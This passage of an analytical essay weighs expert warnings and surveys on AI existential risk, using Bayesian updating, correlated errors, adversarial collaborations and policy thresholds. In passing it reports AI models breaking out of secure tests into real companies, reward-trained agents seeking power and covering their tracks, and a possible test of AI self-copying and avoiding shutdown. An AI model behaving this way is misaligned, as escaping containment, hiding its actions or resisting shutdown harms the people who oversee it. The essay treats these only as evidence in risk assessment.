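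The evidence is better for a cascade in willingness to speak. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. Hendrycks had said much the same about industry leaders in 2023. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported that more people came forward after Coxon, including a former DeepMind researcher on 14 September. Irving told Reuters that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which sounds like a decision about candour.

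But Coxon can't have started all of it, because the employees' letter and Pachocki's post came before his resignation. New evidence better explains the letter and the post. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies. Christiano noted that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which researchers had long suspected could lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks. The recent incidents suggested to him that this danger was more than theoretical. In November he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming", as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026).

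New evidence probably combined with a cascade in which researchers spoke up because others had. The break-in gave researchers a reason to worry more, and it made their worries easier to admit because they sounded less like science fiction. Anonymous surveys could help separate the two effects. If the same researchers had answered in June, August and October, a rise in concern between June and August would point to the break-in, and a rise only after Coxon's post would suggest that researchers were following one another. If their answers stayed the same while public warnings multiplied, researchers had become more willing to voice concerns they already held.

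### The charge of marketing

Many people called Hubinger's post either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at about $2 trillion. Coxon had anticipated the accusation of marketing and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In the Palisade videos, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also insisted they were sincere.

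Insincere people would say that too, so the content of the warnings is better evidence of whether they are sincere. If the warnings were marketing, it would be hard to explain why the head of alignment science would tell future shareholders that his company had no plan for controlling its most important product, or why DeepMind's staff would help a competitor sell shares. The long history of similar estimates also makes it less likely that the warnings were a campaign timed for the offering.

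Anthropic's own warning to investors deserves less weight. Nolan explains that companies must disclose risks in the prospectus for a public offering. A careful lawyer would probably mention catastrophe whether its probability was 0.1% or 20%, so the mention has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The offering went ahead anyway, and by 20 November Anthropic had "newly-minted investors" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

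Other critics questioned the speakers' conduct. Wilkins asked why someone who believed what Christiano said would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano had answered in September that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory audits. Bores's point is a good reason to doubt executives who ask for regulation, but a weaker reason to doubt a researcher who has just resigned. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. That may be a fair criticism of his post, but he could be right about the danger without knowing the remedy.

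### For a reader who knew the surveys

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Someone who knew this would have expected the center to find 350 signatories. Just 2% of the roughly 20,000 authors whom AI Impacts contacted for its next survey would have been enough. The statement should therefore hardly have changed her estimate of AI risk. She did learn from it that the heads of three leading AI companies would put their names to the concern, which she couldn't have learned from an anonymous survey.

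Suppose that in September 2026 she started at 5% and treated Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Christiano, Hinton, Nanda and Irving as seven independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. She would multiply her odds by 128 and reach 87%. If all seven were responding to the same incidents, and those incidents had a combined likelihood ratio of 2, she should reach only about 10%. If she had already adjusted her estimate when she read about the break-in in July, their agreement about it should not change her estimate again. She could still raise it somewhat because of Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan, and again in November when Christiano raised his estimate, because she could not have learned either from the surveys.

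## How far to update, and how to gather more independent opinions

If a reader learns that twenty organisations agree on a claim about AI risk, how far she should update depends on what they have in common. A worked example can illustrate the size of the update, though most of its inputs are guesses.

### An illustrative calculation

The claim is that present methods could not keep a smarter-than-human AI system under human control. The reader starts at 20%, or odds of 1:4. Twenty organisations say that the claim is true, and each of their statements would have a likelihood ratio of 2 if she had heard it alone. If the statements are conditionally independent, her new odds are

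$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2^{20} \approx 262{,}000$$

to 1, which is a probability above 99.999%.

If the organisations' errors are correlated, she can replace 20 with the effective number of experts. For a correlation of 0.4, the steps are

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.4} \approx 2.33, \qquad 2^{2.33} \approx 5.0, \qquad \frac{1}{4} \times 5.0 \approx 1.25$$

and odds of 1.25 to 1 are a probability of about 56%. Other correlations give very different answers:

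| Error correlation | Effective number | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader goes from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | over 99.999% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 119 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 40% |

This method is exact if the organisations' readings of the evidence are equally reliable and equally correlated, their errors are jointly normal, and each reading alone favours the claim by 2 to 1. It can be badly wrong if the organisations all rely on one source.

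Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a source misleads everyone. Each organisation judges correctly with probability 7/9 if the source is sound and 2/9 if it misleads. Its overall competence is then two thirds, so one statement alone still has a ratio of 2. But the ratio for all twenty is

$$\frac{0.8 \times (7/9)^{20} + 0.2 \times (2/9)^{20}}{0.8 \times (2/9)^{20} + 0.2 \times (7/9)^{20}} \approx \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

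which takes the reader to 50%. The first three organisations would have taken her to 48%, so the other seventeen add two percentage points. The correlation between any two organisations is only 0.22 in this case, and the effective-number method would have put her at 78%.

The number of organisations is the only input that is easy to check. The correlation of 0.4 has some support, because Cooke found an average of 0.39 in the Delft panels, but those experts were estimating other things. The starting probability, the ratio of 2 and the 20% chance of a misleading source are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. At a correlation of 0.4, the answer falls from 56% to 39% if each statement has a ratio of 1.5, and rises to 76% if the ratio is 3. With the common source, a reader who started at 5% would end at 17%. The number of organisations matters much less. At a correlation of 0.4, ten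 would have taken her to 53% instead of 56%.

If all twenty organisations had instead denied the claim after relying on the same source, the reader should lower her probability from 20% to about 6%. If she mistakenly treated them as independent, she would lower it to about one in four million.

### Ways to learn more from experts

Twenty more organisations that use the same source would tell the reader almost nothing. She would learn more by finding out what the first twenty relied on. If their statements rest on three separate bodies of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, her probability should be 67%. If they all rest on one, it should be 33%. Tracing each claim takes a few hours of reading and sometimes leads only to another opinion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) looked at the reasons that forecasters gave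 in the 2022 tournament. They found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, and no quantitative models.

Anyone who organises a panel can also ask for estimates before the members talk, which takes one extra questionnaire. This helps because discussion can make opinions more alike without making them more accurate. In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, students' answers converged without the group becoming clearly more accurate. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the same survey before and after a discussion at Harvard of a book about AI extinction, and matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people. Matching separates people who changed their minds from people who left early, though it can't show whether anyone moved closer to the truth.

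Forecasters may have seen other people's estimates long before a panel meets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to anchor on the tournament's published medians, especially under "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The range of estimates might then narrow without any new evidence.

The same questionnaire can ask people for their own impressions separately from their overall views. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment suggests that this would prevent a lot of double counting, because participants who saw the separate signals did almost none. The extra answer takes only a minute to write, but people may misjudge how much of their opinion is their own.

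Sampling across clusters takes more work but provides stronger evidence. Suppose the twenty organisations belong to four schools of thought with five members each, and that errors have a correlation of 0.7 within a school and 0.1 between schools. Their agreement is then as strong as that of 3.8 independent organisations and raises the reader's credence to 77%, compared with 40% if all twenty came from one school. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and want panels to establish whether members disagree about facts, theories or values. These outsiders need time to learn about AI, and if they learn it all from one school they may pick up its errors.

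Outside replication is probably the most expensive method, but it can test the source that experts share, which extra opinions can't do. Suppose an independent team checks the common source in the example, using a test that catches half of all misleading sources and never rejects a sound one. If the source passes, the chance that it misleads falls from 20% to 11%, the likelihood ratio for the twenty organisations' agreement rises from 4 to 8, and the reader's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to 67%. If the source fails, the organisations' agreement no longer supports the claim. Sarma and colleagues want the models behind AI forecasts to get the kind of hostile scrutiny that climate models get, from institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict. The expense would continue, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and testers have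 to write new ones.

Funders can also pay capable people to argue against their views. The Future Fund, a grant-maker that took AI risk seriously, ran a contest for essays about its views on AI. Bates's entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that averages mislead when a forecast multiplies several very uncertain probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but seven times in eight the true risk is about 8% or less. The point is useful, but someone deciding whether to take precautions still needs the average, because the remaining case, with a risk of 73%, accounts for most of the expected harm.

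A prize costs much less than a research programme, but the funder still chooses the judges and may reward only dissent that it finds reasonable. A university department full of sceptics could fund a worried researcher for the same reason, and would face the same difficulty.

### Two groups that tried to find out why they disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to combine several of these methods in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents summarise each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament.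 The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

All participants gave an initial forecast. The sceptics read essays that made the case for AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts who worked on it. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, which suggests a total of roughly 1,200 hours, not counting the organisers' work.

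| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
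| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that most people survived did not count. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

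Debate accounted for little of even the small movement in the table. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which is not a reason to worry less. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly and the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

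Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, but found none that would settle much by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

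Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though social pressure could also contribute. In either case, if a group's members changed their minds together, a reader should not count each of them separately.

For the study in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers picked superforecasters whose risk estimates had stayed below 1% through months of debate in an earlier tournament. Such people might well hold firm whether an argument for AI risk was good or bad. A commenter claimed that the argument must be weak if it can't move smart people with good forecasting records, but this would be strong evidence if the organisers had picked the superforecasters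 at random. The concerned participants came partly from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. The 22 participants therefore provide closer to two independent opinions than 22.

Adversarial collaborations in other subjects also rarely end in conversion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The AI project did at least establish what each side would count as evidence. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again would show, with little effort, whether the break-in of July 2026 changed their views.

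### What experts lose by working apart

Keeping experts apart also prevents them from combining what they know. Suppose a containment system has two barriers and fails only if an AI can get through both. One engineer has found a way through the outer barrier, and another has found a way through the inner one. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the barrier she hasn't studied is also flawed, so each puts the chance of failure at 10%, and the average of their estimates is also 10%. If they told each other what they had found, both would know that the system fails.

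No method of combining the two estimates could have recovered this, because what each author knows can't be read from a number. Keeping experts strictly independent would be especially wasteful in AI safety, where one company may have seen behaviour that another has never tested for.

The best method seems to be to collect estimates before and after people talk, and to publish both sets with the reasons for any change. The second set will usually be more accurate if the discussion spread real evidence. The first set shows how many people had reached the conclusion separately. If both engineers say 100% after their conversation, an outsider should believe them but count them as one well-informed source rather than two confirmations.

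### Acting on unreliable probabilities

Governments may also have to decide before anyone has sorted out which opinions are independent. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if the claim in the worked example is true, and no chance if it is false. The reader's risk estimate is then 9.7% if she gives the claim a 97% probability, 5.6% at 56%, 4.0% at 40%, and 2.0% at 20%, her probability before hearing anyone's opinion.

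Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and two policies would each halve the risk. Compulsory inspections would themselves do 5 units of harm, so they are worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. A long pause in AI development would do 25 units, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. The inspections are worthwhile even if the reader ignores all twenty organisations. The pause is worthwhile if the error correlation is 0.4, but not if it is 0.7. Discounting a consensus therefore matters most for policies that do more harm, and a heavily discounted consensus can still justify less harmful ones.

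Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned similarly. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding, at least for governments. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all of them fail for extinction from AI. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but nothing comparable to extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can combine physics with observations of small asteroid impacts to estimate the danger from large ones, but there is no such theory for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. The third way is personal judgment, but a forecaster's record on elections or wars doesn't show that her judgment is good on extinction. Averaging many forecasts won't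 help if the forecasters share a bias.

They also point out that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. This is a strong objection to treating 1% as more credible than one in a million, but it is weaker against larger estimates. By their formula, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts with the logarithmic score to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%, though these would still have to be about events that resemble AI catastrophes.

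Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is about legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the probability behind the restriction. For this reason they leave aside the possibility that forecasts are too low. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The commenter seems right, but who has to prove what is still a question about values, which better forecasting can't answer.

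*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so this answers only part of their case. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests expressing uncertainty as a range. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a decision-maker may need to know both figures. The reader in the worked example could likewise report a range of 40% to 97%, which would be more honest than picking 56%.

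Governments plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think they should plan for AI in the same way. They suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They add that a probability is of little use to a government that doesn't know how much a policy would change it. The pause in the example was worth considering only because it was assumed to halve the risk, and nobody has measured that effect either. If a pause increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, a higher estimate of AI risk would be a reason not to pause.

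Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) describes an essay they published after Coxon's resignation, in which they argued that alignment alone can't make AI safe. They also called for human oversight and monitoring of AI systems, for organisations to use AI to defend themselves against AI attacks, and for plans to help power and water systems recover. People who put the risk at 10% could support all of this, though they would still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about a pause.
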